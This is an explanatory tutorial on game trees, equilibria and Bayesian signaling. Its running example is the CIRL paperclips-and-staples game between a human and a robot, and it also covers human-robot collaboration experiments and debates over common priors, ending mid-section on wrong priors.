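# Game Trees for a Human Who Chooses First and a Robot That Responds

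## The parts of a game tree and the running example

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one party's choice depends on what another party chooses. A game tree, also called the extensive form of a game, is a drawing of such a situation. It shows who moves when, what each mover knows, which options each has, and what everyone receives at the end of every path. In the trees discussed here, a human picks one of several options, a robot sees the pick and then acts, and the outcome depends on both choices. A cook who lays out a few ingredients and leaves the rest of the meal to a kitchen robot is in roughly this position.

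John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave game theory its first general mathematical formulation in 1944, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*. Harold Kuhn gave the general definition of the game tree in 1953, extending one that von Neumann had published in 1928. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined a game in which a human and a robot receive the same payoff, but only the human knows at the start what that payoff depends on. Stuart Russell, one of the paper's co-authors, later called such games assistance games, and *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) treats the 2016 model as their base case.

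### The office-supplies game

The 2016 paper includes an example about making paperclips and staples that is small enough to work through by hand. The human moves first and makes two paperclips (2,0), one of each (1,1), or two staples (0,2), with the number of paperclips written first. The robot sees what the human made, then makes 90 paperclips (90,0), 50 of each (50,50), or 90 staples (0,90), and the game ends.

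Russell (2019) remarks in a note in *Human Compatible* that the numbers serve only to make the game interesting. They do so by giving the robot a trade-off. A mixed batch contains 100 items and a single-kind batch only 90, so making only one kind is better only if the human likes that kind a good deal more than the other.

How much the human likes each kind is the job of the preference parameter θ, a number between 0 and 1. Every paperclip is worth θ and every staple 1−θ, whoever made it, so the payoff is

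θ × (all paperclips) + (1−θ) × (all staples).

Russell gives the payoffs in dollars. If a paperclip is worth 45 cents and a staple 55 cents, then 10 paperclips and 20 staples are worth 10 × $0.45 + 20 × $0.55 = $15.50. The two values always add up to one dollar, which loses no generality because only their ratio affects the choices. Both players receive the same amount, and the robot has no preferences of its own about staples or paperclips.

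Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the game as a series of states and actions. Russell draws it as a tree in *Human Compatible*, with the human at the top and three robot points below. Russell (2019), in *Provably Beneficial AI*, a set of lecture slides, draws the same tree for a human with θ = 0.49, who likes staples very slightly more than paperclips. With the payoffs worked out for that human, the whole tree looks like this:

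```
HUMAN
 |
 +-- (2,0) -- ROBOT
 |             +-- (90,0)    92 paperclips,  0 staples   $45.08
 |             +-- (50,50)   52 paperclips, 50 staples   $50.98
 |             +-- (0,90)     2 paperclips, 90 staples   $46.88
 |
 +-- (1,1) -- ROBOT
 |             +-- (90,0)    91 paperclips,  1 staple    $45.10
 |             +-- (50,50)   51 paperclips, 51 staples   $51.00
 |             +-- (0,90)     1 paperclip,  91 staples   $46.90
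 |
 +-- (0,2) -- ROBOT
               +-- (90,0)    90 paperclips,  2 staples   $45.12
               +-- (50,50)   50 paperclips, 52 staples   $51.02
               +-- (0,90)     0 paperclips, 92 staples   $46.92
```

The top line, for example, comes from 92 × $0.49 + 0 × $0.51 = $45.08. A different θ would change the dollar amounts but not the shape of the tree.

### Reading the tree

A decision point is a place in the tree where a player has to choose. This tree has four, one for the human and three for the robot. Each line leaving a decision point is a branch, which represents one available action. The lines stop at nine end points, each of which has a payoff for every player. Most games need two numbers at each end point, but this one needs only one because the human and the robot always receive the same amount, which makes it a common-payoff game.

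Many trees also have chance moves, where nobody chooses and each branch has a fixed probability. Suppose the robot's machine jammed one time in ten and then produced nothing. The robot's choice of (50,50) after (1,1) would lead to a chance move with two branches, one ending at $51.00 and the other at $1.00, the value of the human's own two items. The expected payoff weights each amount by its probability, giving 0.9 × $51.00 + 0.1 × $1.00 = $46.00. The tree above has no chance moves, but if the robot did not know what the human wants, the tree would start with a chance move that draws θ.

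The last part of a game tree is the information set, a group of points that the player about to move cannot tell apart. A dashed line or a loop around the points usually marks it. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *14.2 Representations of Games*, require every point in the group to belong to the same player and offer the same actions. Otherwise, the player could work out which point it was at from the available actions.

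The robot watches the human make the two items, so each of its three decision points is an information set by itself. Game theorists say that such a game has perfect information. If the human made the items behind a screen, the tree would still have four decision points and nine end points, but the robot's three points would form a single information set, and the robot would have to make the same batch at all three. The section *10.5.1 Game Trees* in LaValle's planning textbook suggests that picturing what the players know is perhaps the most helpful thing about drawing trees.

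### Counting strategies

A strategy is a plan that assigns one action to every information set where the player might have to move. When θ is fixed, the human moves once, so the human's three strategies are the three picks.

The robot also moves only once in any actual play, yet it has far more strategies. Its plan has to name a batch for (2,0), a batch for (1,1) and a batch for (0,2). With three possibilities for each, that makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 response plans, "response plan" being a convenient name for the strategy of a robot that moves second. Two of the 27 are worth singling out:

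- The copying plan makes more of whatever the human made: 90 paperclips after (2,0), 50 of each after (1,1), and 90 staples after (0,2).
- The mixing plan makes 50 of each after any pick.

Behind the screen only three plans would survive, one for each batch, and the copying plan would not be among them.

A plan has to cover even the picks the human never makes, because the human compares the three picks by what would happen after each one. If the plan had no entry for (0,2), there would be no way to value making two staples, and so no way to tell whether (1,1) was the better choice.

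The same imbalance appears in Poole and Mackworth's game about sharing two identical items. Andy proposes to keep both, split them, or give both away, and Barb then accepts or rejects the proposal. Andy has 3 strategies and Barb has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which makes 24 pairs, compared with 3 × 27 = 81 in the office-supplies game.

These counts leave out randomizing. The robot could roll a 27-sided die before the game and follow whichever plan came up, or it could roll a three-sided die after seeing the human's pick. Weisstein, in *Extensive-Form Game*, reports Kuhn's 1953 result that, in any finite tree, each method can produce any odds over the end points that the other can, provided the player has perfect recall. Perfect recall means that the player remembers its own earlier moves and everything it knew when it made them.

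### One chooser or two

Game trees look almost the same as the more familiar decision trees, but a decision tree has only one chooser, and everything else that happens in it is chance.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference between a decision tree and a game tree with a traveler who must cross a river by one of three bridges. The first is safe, the second carries a 10 percent risk of death from falling rocks, and the third a 20 percent risk from cobras. These options form a decision tree whose three branches end in survival chances of 100, 90 and 80 percent, so the traveler should take the safe bridge. If the traveler is instead a fugitive, and an armed pursuer chooses one of the bridges to wait at on the far side, the tree becomes a game tree because it has a second chooser. The pursuer's branches have no fixed probabilities, since where she waits depends on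 where she expects the fugitive to cross, and the fugitive is trying to guess what she expects.

Fixing one player's strategy turns the game tree back into a decision tree for the other player. If the fugitive learned that the pursuer picks her bridge by rolling a die, with a one-in-three chance for each, the pursuer's decision would become a chance move like the rocks. The fugitive's chances of escape would be 2/3 at the safe bridge, 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.60 under the rocks and 2/3 × 0.8 ≈ 0.53 among the cobras, so the safe bridge would again be the right choice.

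The same thing happens with office supplies. Suppose the robot follows the copying plan and θ is 0.49. Of the nine end points only three remain within reach, and the human chooses among them:

- (2,0), followed by 90 paperclips, pays $45.08.
- (1,1), followed by 50 of each, pays $51.00.
- (0,2), followed by 90 staples, pays $46.92.

The human should make one of each. If the robot follows the mixing plan instead, the three amounts are $50.98, $51.00 and $51.02, and the human should make two staples. Fixing the human's pick also leaves a single decision, this time for the robot. If the pick is (1,1), the robot's branches are worth $45.10, $51.00 and $46.90.

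Whether to fix the human in this way is a big decision in modeling a robot assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their approach with an earlier model of assistance by Fern and colleagues (2014), which treats the human as part of the robot's environment. That model is easier to work with because only the robot's choices have to be optimized. But the human in it cannot choose one of each *because of* what the robot will do next. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues keep the human as a second chooser, which they regard as crucial to modeling the human's incentive to teach the robot.

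### Best responses and Nash equilibrium

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against a fixed strategy of the other player. Fixing the other player's strategy leaves a decision tree, and solving that tree gives a best response. For the human with θ = 0.49, the best response is (1,1) to the copying plan and (0,2) to the mixing plan.

A player can have several best responses. Against a human who makes one of each, the robot can get at most $51.00, and any plan that answers (1,1) with 50 of each achieves this. The plan's other two entries are never used, so they can be anything, and 3 × 3 = 9 of the 27 response plans are best responses to (1,1).

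This still leaves the question of which strategy to hold fixed. Russell points out in *Human Compatible* that the reasoning looks circular, because the right choice for the human depends on how the robot will respond, and the right response depends on how the human chooses. John Nash's answer was to look for a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Such a pair is called a Nash equilibrium.

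Checking a pair means checking whether either player could gain by switching alone. The pair of (1,1) and the copying plan pays $51.00. The human would drop to $45.08 or $46.92 by switching, and the robot would drop to $45.10 or $46.90 by answering (1,1) with another batch, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. The pair of (0,2) and the mixing plan, which pays $51.02, is also an equilibrium. The pair of (1,1) and the mixing plan is not an equilibrium, because the human could gain two cents by making two staples instead.

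By definition, an equilibrium need not give the best available result. The first of these equilibria pays two cents less than the second.

### What a table of strategies leaves out

There is a second standard way to write down a game. The normal form is a table with one player's strategies as rows, the other's as columns, and the payoffs in the cells. The full table for the office-supplies game has 3 rows and 27 columns. Three of the columns, again for θ = 0.49, are enough to show how it works:

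| Human's pick | Copying plan | Mixing plan | Always 90 staples |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,0) | $45.08 | $50.98 | $46.88 |
| (1,1) | $51.00 | $51.00 | $46.90 |
| (0,2) | $46.92 | $51.02 | $46.92 |

Because the players share one payoff, equilibria are easy to find in the table. A cell is a Nash equilibrium if no other cell in its row or column has a higher payoff. However, the table needs 81 cells because it repeats each of the nine different amounts nine times, while the tree needs only nine end points.

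As Weisstein explains, the tree records timing and information that the table omits. This is a bigger problem than the table's size. Someone who had only the 3-by-27 table could not distinguish the office-supplies game from one in which the human presses one of 3 buttons and the robot simultaneously presses one of 27. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* notes that people commonly use tables for simultaneous choices and trees for choices made in order, though neither pairing is required. Every tree can be converted into a table, but the table alone is not enough to reconstruct the tree.

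The table also does not show which parts of play are games in themselves, and this matters for the equilibrium with the copying plan. That plan answers two staples with 90 more staples, for $46.92. A robot that knew θ was 0.49 and saw two staples would do better to make 50 of each, for $51.02. The copying plan's response would therefore earn $4.10 less, and the prospect of that response keeps the human from making two staples. The pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium in the table because the human never makes two staples, so the bad response never lowers anyone's payoff. In the tree, the robot's decision after (0,2) is a separate point with its own three payoffs. One can examine it before asking what the human will do, which is the idea behind backward induction.

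## Solving the tree when the robot knows what the human wants

Backward induction solves a game tree from its last moves to its first. At each of the last decision points, every option leads to an end point, so the player chooses the one with their highest payoff. That payoff becomes the value of the decision point, and whoever moves just before can treat the decision point as an end point. Repeating this up to the top of the tree gives every player a complete strategy.

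### Working through the nine end points

Suppose the robot knows θ, and take a human with θ = 0.8, who values a paperclip at 80 cents and a staple at 20. Two paperclips followed by 90 more come to 92 × $0.80 = $73.60. The same arithmetic gives the other eight amounts:

| Human's pick | Robot makes (90,0) | Robot makes (50,50) | Robot makes (0,90) | Value of the robot's point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
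| (2,0) | $73.60 | $51.60 | $19.60 | $73.60 |
| (1,1) | $73.00 | $51.00 | $19.00 | $73.00 |
| (0,2) | $72.40 | $50.40 | $18.40 | $72.40 |

The robot moves last, so we solve its three decision points first. Making 90 paperclips is the best choice in every row, and the last column shows its payoff. The human then compares only the payoffs in that column and makes two paperclips. The robot makes 90 more, for a total payoff of $73.60. The full solution also has the robot make 90 paperclips after either of the human's other two choices.

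For the human with θ = 0.49, the robot does best by making 50 of each at all three points, which is the mixing plan. The human therefore makes two staples, and the total is $51.02.

In both cases the robot makes the same batch whatever it has seen. By the time it moves, the human's two items already exist, and they add the same amount to each of the robot's options. Without them, the batches are worth 90θ, 50 and 90(1−θ). A robot that knows θ therefore doesn't need to watch the human. It should make only paperclips when θ is above 5/9 (about 0.556), only staples when θ is below 4/9 (about 0.444), and 50 of each in between.

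When the robot knows θ, the human's pick can't change the robot's batch, so it adds only the value of the human's own two items, which is 2θ, 1 or 2(1−θ). Since 1 is the average of the other two values, picking one of each is never the single best choice. It can be better than both alternatives only if the robot learns something from it.

### Subgames and subgame perfect equilibrium

A subgame is a part of a tree that is itself a game. It begins at a decision point that is alone in its information set and includes everything that can follow. It also cannot split an information set, because a player who cannot tell a point inside the subgame from one outside it cannot treat the subgame as a separate problem.

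The office-supplies tree has four subgames: the whole game and one starting at each of the robot's three decision points. If a screen hid the human's choice from the robot, those three points would share an information set, and the whole game would be the only subgame.

A subgame perfect equilibrium, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, is a pair of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. Only the robot moves in the three small subgames, so equilibrium there just requires the robot to choose a best batch. Backward induction selects a best option at every decision point, including those that play never reaches, so it always produces a subgame perfect equilibrium. At θ = 0.8 there is exactly one, because no two options tie at any decision point.

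### Why Nash equilibrium is too weak

Game theorists often motivate subgame perfection with threats that a player would not want to carry out. Two players with the same payoff have no reason to threaten each other, so one might expect plain Nash equilibrium to be enough for them. It isn't. Suppose θ is 0.8 and the robot has this response plan:

- After (2,0), make 90 staples, for a total of $19.60.
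- After (1,1), make 90 staples, for a total of $19.00.
- After (0,2), make 90 paperclips, for a total of $72.40.

The human's best response is to make two staples, even though they like paperclips four times as much. If the human makes two staples, the robot cannot do better than making 90 paperclips. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but it pays $1.20 less than the best result.

As with the copying plan at θ = 0.49, the problem is in responses that the robot never has to carry out. After the human makes two paperclips, making 90 staples would be worth $54.00 less than making 90 paperclips. Subgame perfection rules the pair out because the robot's response to (2,0) is not optimal in the subgame that starts there.

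Of the 81 pairs of strategies at θ = 0.8, 19 are Nash equilibria, but only one of these is subgame perfect. The human makes two paperclips in nine of the 19, for a total of $73.60, one of each in six, for $73.00, and two staples in four, for $72.40. The counts are the same at θ = 0.49, with the roles of (2,0) and (0,2) reversed, and the copying plan paired with (1,1) is one of the six equilibria in which the human makes one of each.

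A robot could end up with a plan like this unintentionally if it learned by trial and error alongside a human who always made two staples, because it would get no feedback on its other two responses. The robot can switch both bad responses to 90 paperclips while the human is still making staples, and the total stays at $72.40. Once the human knows about the change, they can switch to two paperclips and gain $1.20. The robot doesn't need to predict the human's pick to fix its plan, because 90 paperclips is its best batch after every pick.

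### Why the method finds the best end point

With a shared payoff and perfect information, backward induction does more than find an equilibrium. It finds the highest payoff anywhere in the tree.

The value of each decision point equals the highest payoff among the end points below it. This is true at the last decision points because the player there takes the largest payoff. One level up, the player takes the largest of several values, each of which is already the best payoff on its branch, so the result is the best payoff on all those branches. The same step works at every level up to the top. It makes no difference whose turn it is, because both players want to maximize the same number, so one person choosing both moves would get the same payoff.

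The same argument holds when the tree includes chance moves. The value of a chance move is its expected payoff. Improving the plan on one branch never prevents improving it on another, so the method finds the plan with the highest expected payoff, though an unlucky draw can still lead to a poor end point.

Ties are harmless too. If two batches were worth the same to the robot, they would also be worth the same to the human, so the robot's choice between them would not change the value passed up the tree. Ties can matter when the players' payoffs differ. In the sharing game described earlier, if Andy proposes to keep both items, Barb gets nothing whether she accepts or rejects, but Andy gets two items if she accepts and none if she rejects. He should propose to keep both if he expects her to accept, and otherwise propose to split them.

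The argument also assumes that the robot can choose separately at each of its decision points. Suppose the robot did not know whether θ was 0.8 or 0.49. After seeing the same pick, it would have to make the same batch for both humans, although one wants 90 paperclips and the other wants 50 of each, so its decision points could no longer be solved one by one.

### A robot that solved puzzles with a game tree

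Full-information trees have also guided a physical robot. In *General Framework for the Optimization of the Human-Robot Collaboration Decision-Making Process* (Hani Daniel Zakaria, Lengagne and colleagues, 2021), people worked with a humanoid robot called Nao to solve Camelot Jr. puzzles, in which players place cubes to build a path between two figurines. The human moved first in each round and could place a cube correctly, place one wrongly, or wait. Nao, which knew the solution, could then place a cube correctly, remove a misplaced one, or wait. One round therefore had the same shape as the office-supplies game, with three human moves, three robot responses to each, and nine end points.

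The payoffs were different for the two players. Each player's score for an action was

(time for the whole round ÷ time for the action) × G × R.

G was 1 if the action advanced the puzzle, 0 if it changed nothing and −1 if it set the puzzle back. R was the part the designers changed to suit their goal. In a baseline version R was always 1. In a version meant to save time, R became −1 when the slower player made a useful move after the faster player had already made one. With 20 seconds for a human move and 60 for a robot move, a helpful robot move scored 80 ÷ 60 ≈ 1.33, and the time-saving version gave Nao these scores:

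| Human's move | Nao places a cube | Nao waits | Nao removes a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct placement | −1.33 | 0 | −1.33 |
| Waits | 1.33 | 0 | −1.33 |
| Wrong placement | −1.33 | 0 | 1.33 |

The baseline differed only in the top left cell, which was +1.33. The baseline robot would therefore add a cube after a correct human move, while the time-saving robot would do nothing and let the faster human continue. Nao waited for the human's move and then chose the highest-scoring option, which is the robot's half of backward induction. Hani Daniel Zakaria and colleagues did not assume that people would follow an equilibrium strategy.

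Twenty volunteers each solved three puzzles with the time-saving version. Nao pointed to cubes and told people where to put them, but for safety it didn't move any itself. The team had too few participants to test the baseline, so it used the recorded human moves to calculate how long the baseline robot would have taken. In one example, a participant made a mistake and then placed two cubes correctly. This took 140 seconds, compared with a calculated 160 for the baseline. On average across all participants, the time-saving version was faster on the first of the five puzzles but slower on the last three.

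The researchers attributed this to people who made many mistakes. When Nao waited, these people got more turns and made more errors. The tree left out those later errors because it covered only one round and stopped before the next human move. A true subgame includes everything that can follow. Since this tree did not, even a correct solution was only as good as the scores at its end points.

A third version estimated how much time each policy would need per correctly placed cube, given how often the human made mistakes, and followed the faster policy. The team tested it only in simulation, with the human's error rate known in advance, and reported time savings of up to 66.7 percent. The largest saving came from letting a human who made no mistakes work alone. At 15 seconds per human move and 75 per robot move, the human can place four cubes in 60 seconds, while taking turns with the robot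 takes 2 × 15 + 2 × 75 = 180 seconds, so working alone saves 66.7 percent of the time.

The simulations also showed up to 50.6 percent fewer human errors, but this number is misleading because it compares the human's error rate per move with the share of wrong moves in each game, averaged over games. Suppose a human gets half of all moves wrong and never waits. A two-cube puzzle ends as soon as they place one cube correctly, because the robot adds the other. Half of the games then have no errors, a quarter have one error in two moves, an eighth have two in three, and so on. The average is about 31 percent, so by this measure errors have fallen by 39 percent, even though the human still gets half of all moves wrong.

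### Later planners

More recent systems have kept the tree but changed how it represents the human. *Active interaction strategy generation for human-robot collaboration based on trust* (Guo, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used a Baxter robot that decided whether to grasp each object on a simulated conveyor belt, while a human could step in. The planner treated stepping in as a chance move whose probability depended on the human's trust in the robot, so its tree was a decision tree. It calculated the expected number of steps for every sequence of robot actions, carried out the first action of the best sequence, updated its estimate of trust, and planned again.

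In one example, the robot could grasp a glass cup only 35 percent of the time. A successful grasp took one step and a failed one took three. If the robot tried to grasp the cup and the human stepped in, the task took two steps when the robot would have succeeded and one when it would have failed. If the robot held back, the task took one step when the human stepped in at once and three when they didn't. Suppose the human steps in with probability q, whatever the robot does. Grasping then takes 2.30 − 0.95q steps on average and holding back takes 3 − 2q, so the robot should hold back when q is above two-thirds.

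In trials where the human stepped in once, this planner needed about 27 to 40 percent fewer steps than a robot that decided at random whether to grasp. That is a weak comparison, and the experimenters fixed in advance when the human would step in.

In *Synergy Over Spiral* (Dhar and Saha, 2025), the human still makes choices, but the robot goes first. A simulated warehouse robot offers low or high assistance, the worker responds with normal or high effort, and the model solves for a subgame perfect equilibrium in each of 50 picking tasks. Productivity rose from 50 to 98 when Dhar and Saha changed what counted as a success in their trust model. At first the worker's effort had to match the robot's assistance, but later the robot only had to reduce the worker's fatigue. As with the puzzle robot, the results depended heavily on the numbers put into the tree.

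Other planners deal with people whose choices the robot cannot control. In *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (2025), the human and the robot take turns, and the robot adjusts its strategy as it observes the human, who may have a different goal. *A Model of Concurrent and Compliant Human-Robot Joint Action* describes a planner that prepares a robot action for every state, so that the robot can go along with whatever the human decides to do, even if that is nothing.

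## How the robot responds when preferences are hidden

The robot needs to watch the human only when it does not know θ. The human's choice is then its only evidence about θ, so if the human makes two staples, the robot has to infer from that what the human prefers.

The players' reasoning already looked circular when θ was known. With θ hidden, it also seems to require endless guessing about what each player thinks the other believes. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, blamed this regress for game theory's slow progress with players who don't know each other's payoffs, and he avoided it by adding a lottery.

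### A chance move that draws θ

In Harsanyi's construction, a chance move at the start of the game settles everything the players are unsure about. Each player sees only part of the result, but they all know the odds. In the office-supplies game, chance draws θ, only the human sees it, and the two then make their items as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the game up this way, with every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

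The lottery turns the robot's ignorance of the payoffs into ignorance of a chance move, which an information set can represent. Harsanyi called the result a Bayesian game. A player's private information is its type, so the human's type is θ. The lottery's odds are the prior, the robot's belief about θ before it sees the human's pick.

A tree covering every θ from 0 to 1 would have infinitely many branches. This smaller version has only two possible humans, each with probability 1/2:

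```
CHANCE
 |
 +-- θ = 0.49 -- HUMAN
 |                +-- (2,0) -- ROBOT, set A
 |                +-- (1,1) -- ROBOT, set B
 |                +-- (0,2) -- ROBOT, set C
 |
 +-- θ = 0.80 -- HUMAN
                  +-- (2,0) -- ROBOT, set A
                  +-- (1,1) -- ROBOT, set B
                  +-- (0,2) -- ROBOT, set C
```

Each of the robot's six decision points leads to the usual three batches, which makes 18 end points. The six points form only three information sets, one for each pick, because the robot can't tell the upper set A point from the lower one. It therefore still has 27 response plans. In the full game, each information set contains a point for every value of θ, but the robot still has 27 plans.

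The human has more strategies when preferences are hidden, because each strategy must name a pick for every type. The small tree has 3 × 3 = 9 strategies, and in the full game a strategy is a rule that assigns a pick to every number between 0 and 1. The rule covers tastes the human doesn't have because the robot needs all of it to interpret a pick. What the robot can infer when the human makes two staples depends on which other types would also make two staples.

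### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium

Subgame perfection is no help in this tree. A subgame can't start at a robot point, because none of those points is alone in its information set. It can't start at one of the human's points either, because it would contain one point from each of the robot's sets and leave out the other. The only subgame is the whole game, so every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect, including this one:

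- The human with θ = 0.8 makes one of each, and the robot makes 90 paperclips, for $73.00.
- The human with θ = 0.49 makes two staples, and the robot makes 50 of each, for $51.02.
- Neither human makes two paperclips. If one did, the robot would make 90 staples.

Neither human can gain by switching. The human with θ = 0.8 would drop to $19.60 by making two paperclips and to $50.40 by making two staples. The human with θ = 0.49 would drop to $46.88 or $45.10, depending on which other choice it made. The robot also responds as well as it can to the two picks it actually sees.

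The robot's response to two paperclips, making 90 staples, is bad whichever human made the paperclips. Ninety staples are worth $18.00 to one human and $45.90 to the other, while 50 paperclips and 50 staples are worth $50.00 to both. The robot therefore could not justify its response by any belief about which human it was facing.

Perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules this out by giving the robot a belief at each information set, meaning a probability for every point in the set. It has two conditions:

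- Every strategy is optimal given the beliefs. Each type of human makes the best pick against the robot's response plan, and the robot makes the best batch at each information set, including those that play never reaches.
- The beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies, which means after every pick that has a positive probability under the human's strategy.

The second condition does not determine the robot's belief after a pick that should never happen, which is one way a game can have several equilibria. But the robot must still hold some belief after such a pick and make the best batch for that belief, which excludes the 90 staples.

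This kind of equilibrium can be tricky to define for every possible tree, but signaling games have a simple standard definition, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024). In a signaling game, a player with private information moves first, and a player without it sees the move and responds. In one of the lecture's examples, a worker who knows their own ability chooses how much education to get, and the labor market then sets a wage. Workers get too much education because they want to signal high ability. The office-supplies game has the same structure, except that the human and the robot share a payoff, so the human has nothing to gain from misleading the robot.

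Battigalli (2025), in *Signaling Games and Equilibrium*, describes a case-by-case form of backward induction that finds every equilibrium of such games where nobody randomizes. In the office-supplies game, one can fix a strategy for the human, work out what the robot should believe after each pick, find its best batches given those beliefs, and check whether the human would want to change strategy.

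### From the pick to the batch

For a fixed human strategy, Bayes' rule gives the robot's belief after a pick:

probability of θ given the pick = (prior probability of θ × probability that a human with this θ makes the pick) ÷ (overall probability of the pick).

If each type always makes the same pick, the robot rules out every θ that would have led to a different pick and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. The result is called the posterior.

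Let m be the mean of θ under the posterior. A paperclip has an expected value of m and a staple an expected value of 1−m, so the three batches have expected values of 90m, 50 and 90(1−m), as in the known case but with m in place of θ. A robot that is unsure about θ should therefore make the same batch as a robot that is certain θ equals m, and the cut-offs of 4/9 and 5/9 apply to m.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general version for what they call apprenticeship games, in which the human acts during a learning phase and the robot then works alone. They illustrate it with a human who splits the range into thirds, making two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips if it is above 2/3. Under a uniform prior, where all values are equally likely, seeing two staples leaves the robot with a uniform posterior from 0 to 1/3. The mean is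 1/6, and 90 staples are worth 90 × 5/6 = $75. The other picks work the same way:

| Human's pick | Range of θ left | Mean | 90 paperclips | 50 of each | 90 staples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,2) | 0 to 1/3 | 1/6 | $15 | $50 | **$75** |
| (1,1) | 1/3 to 2/3 | 1/2 | $45 | **$50** | $45 |
| (2,0) | 2/3 to 1 | 5/6 | **$75** | $50 | $15 |

The best response is the copying plan. The three picks are equally likely, so the robot's batch is worth ($75 + $50 + $75) ÷ 3 = $66.67 on average. A robot that couldn't see the pick would estimate θ as 1/2 on average and make 50 of each, for $50.00. A robot that knew θ would average $67.78, so in this case seeing a single pick provides most of the benefit of knowing θ.

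Hadfield-Menell shows that the copying plan is also the best response to a literal human, who picks whatever is best in itself and ignores what the robot will infer. This human makes two staples when θ is below 1/2 and two paperclips when it is above, so the mean of θ is 1/4 given two staples and 3/4 given two paperclips. They make one of each only if θ is exactly 1/2. That has probability zero under a uniform prior, so Bayes' rule doesn't strictly apply, but 1/2 is the only value consistent with that choice.

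The robot's batch is worth $67.50 on average with the literal human, more than with the human who splits the range into thirds. The split does worse because some people make one paperclip and one staple even though they would prefer 90 paperclips or 90 staples. With θ = 0.6, for example, the human makes one of each and gets 51 of each, worth $51.00. By making two paperclips, they would get 92 paperclips, worth $55.20. Splitting into thirds is therefore not a best response to the copying plan, so the pair is not an equilibrium and illustrates only the robot's side of the problem.

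### When the mean is not enough

Using the mean of θ works because the payoff is linear in θ, so raising θ by 0.1 always adds the same amount to a batch's value. Suppose instead that 90 paperclips were worth 90θ². Under a uniform prior, the mean of θ is 1/2, and the payoff at the mean is 90 × 1/4 = $22.50. But the mean of θ² is 1/3, so the expected payoff is 90 × 1/3 = $30.00. If the robot could also make a batch that was always worth $25.00, using the mean of θ would lead it to choose that batch, which is worth $5.00 less on average than the paperclips.

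The $7.50 gap between the two calculations is 90 times the variance of θ, which is 1/12 for a uniform prior. The mean of θ does not capture this variance. The robot could instead track the mean of θ², since the payoff is linear in θ². If some batches depended on θ and others on θ², the robot would need both means.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not restrict their theorem to linear payoffs, even though their definition of the game allows payoffs of any form. They also give a version of the result that does not depend on linearity, in which the robot should maximize the *average reward function*. This is the same as using the average θ only when the payoff is linear.

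The shortcut also requires that the robot can't learn more about θ. A robot that is certain θ is 1/2 and one that thinks θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 both have a mean of 1/2, so both should make 50 of each item, for an expected $50.00. If they could ask the human first, the certain robot would gain nothing, but the other would find out which item the human wanted and make 90 of it, for $90.00. In longer games, the robot may therefore need its full belief about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this belief and the current state of the world are all it needs to play its part in an optimal pair of strategies.

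### Do the human and the robot share a prior?

This analysis assumes that both players know the odds of the opening lottery. Economists call this the common-prior assumption. Harsanyi suggested picturing each player as a random draw from a population with a known mix of types. For a robot sold to thousands of offices, the prior might be the share of customers with each value of θ.

He admitted that the lottery is unrealistic, since it seems to imply that the human exists for a moment before having any preferences. Reinhard Selten suggested a version that avoids this by treating each type of human as a separate player. Every type makes a pick, and the lottery then decides whose pick counts. This leaves the analysis of the game essentially unchanged.

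The more common objection is that people with different priors need not be irrational. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (2008) asks why economists accept that people have their own utility functions but resist letting them have their own probabilities, when standard expected utility theory derives both. Lecture notes from Ohio State University explain Harsanyi's defense of the common prior, which is that apparent differences in priors should come from differences in information the model leaves out. If the human thinks most offices prefer paperclips and the robot's prior favors staples, one of them may have sales figures that the other lacks. In that case, the figures belong in the tree as another chance move.

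Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* recommends a common prior unless there are special reasons against it, and extends the theory to cases without one. Hanson (2006) describes a continuing disagreement between Robert Aumann and others, who hold that rational people with the same information should have the same beliefs, and critics such as Morris, who do not find the argument compelling.

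The defense looks weaker for a robot and a human than for two people. A designer may have given the robot a uniform prior only because it was convenient, in which case missing information doesn't explain why the human disagrees with it.

The office-supplies game does not require a fully shared prior. The human sees θ, so they never have to estimate it, and the conditions for perfect Bayesian equilibrium use only the robot's prior. The human only has to predict the robot's response plan. Knowing the robot's prior helps, but many different priors lead to the same plan.

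A human may not know the robot's prior, however, and this can be hard to fit into Harsanyi's framework. *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) discusses a similar example. One person knows whether it is raining. Another gives rain a probability of either 40 or 50 percent, and the first person considers these two equally likely whether or not it is raining. Both people know all of this about each other. No common prior can produce these beliefs, because under a common prior the 50 percent estimate would be more likely when it is raining than when it is not. Similarly, a human who knows θ but is unsure about the robot's prior may hold beliefs that no single lottery could generate.

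A deeper criticism is that there may never have been a time when the players shared a prior. *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* argues that if the possible states only describe what people believe about each other, this earlier stage is meaningless. Bonanno and Nehring reply that the assumption of a shared prior can be understood without an earlier stage. Roughly, it requires that two people never knowingly have different expectations of the same quantity. The rain example fails this test because we can construct a quantity that the first person expects to be 0.11 and the second expects to be 0.12, and both know they differ.

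### What a wrong prior does

The robot's prior can also be wrong about the people it meets. Suppose θ is really uniform from 0 to 1 and the human is literal, but the robot's prior is uniform from 0.4 to 0.6. After two staples, the robot's posterior runs from 0.4 to 0.5, with a mean of 0.45. This is just above 4/9, so the robot makes 50 of each. After two paperclips, the mean is 0.55, just below 5/9, so the robot again makes 50 of each.

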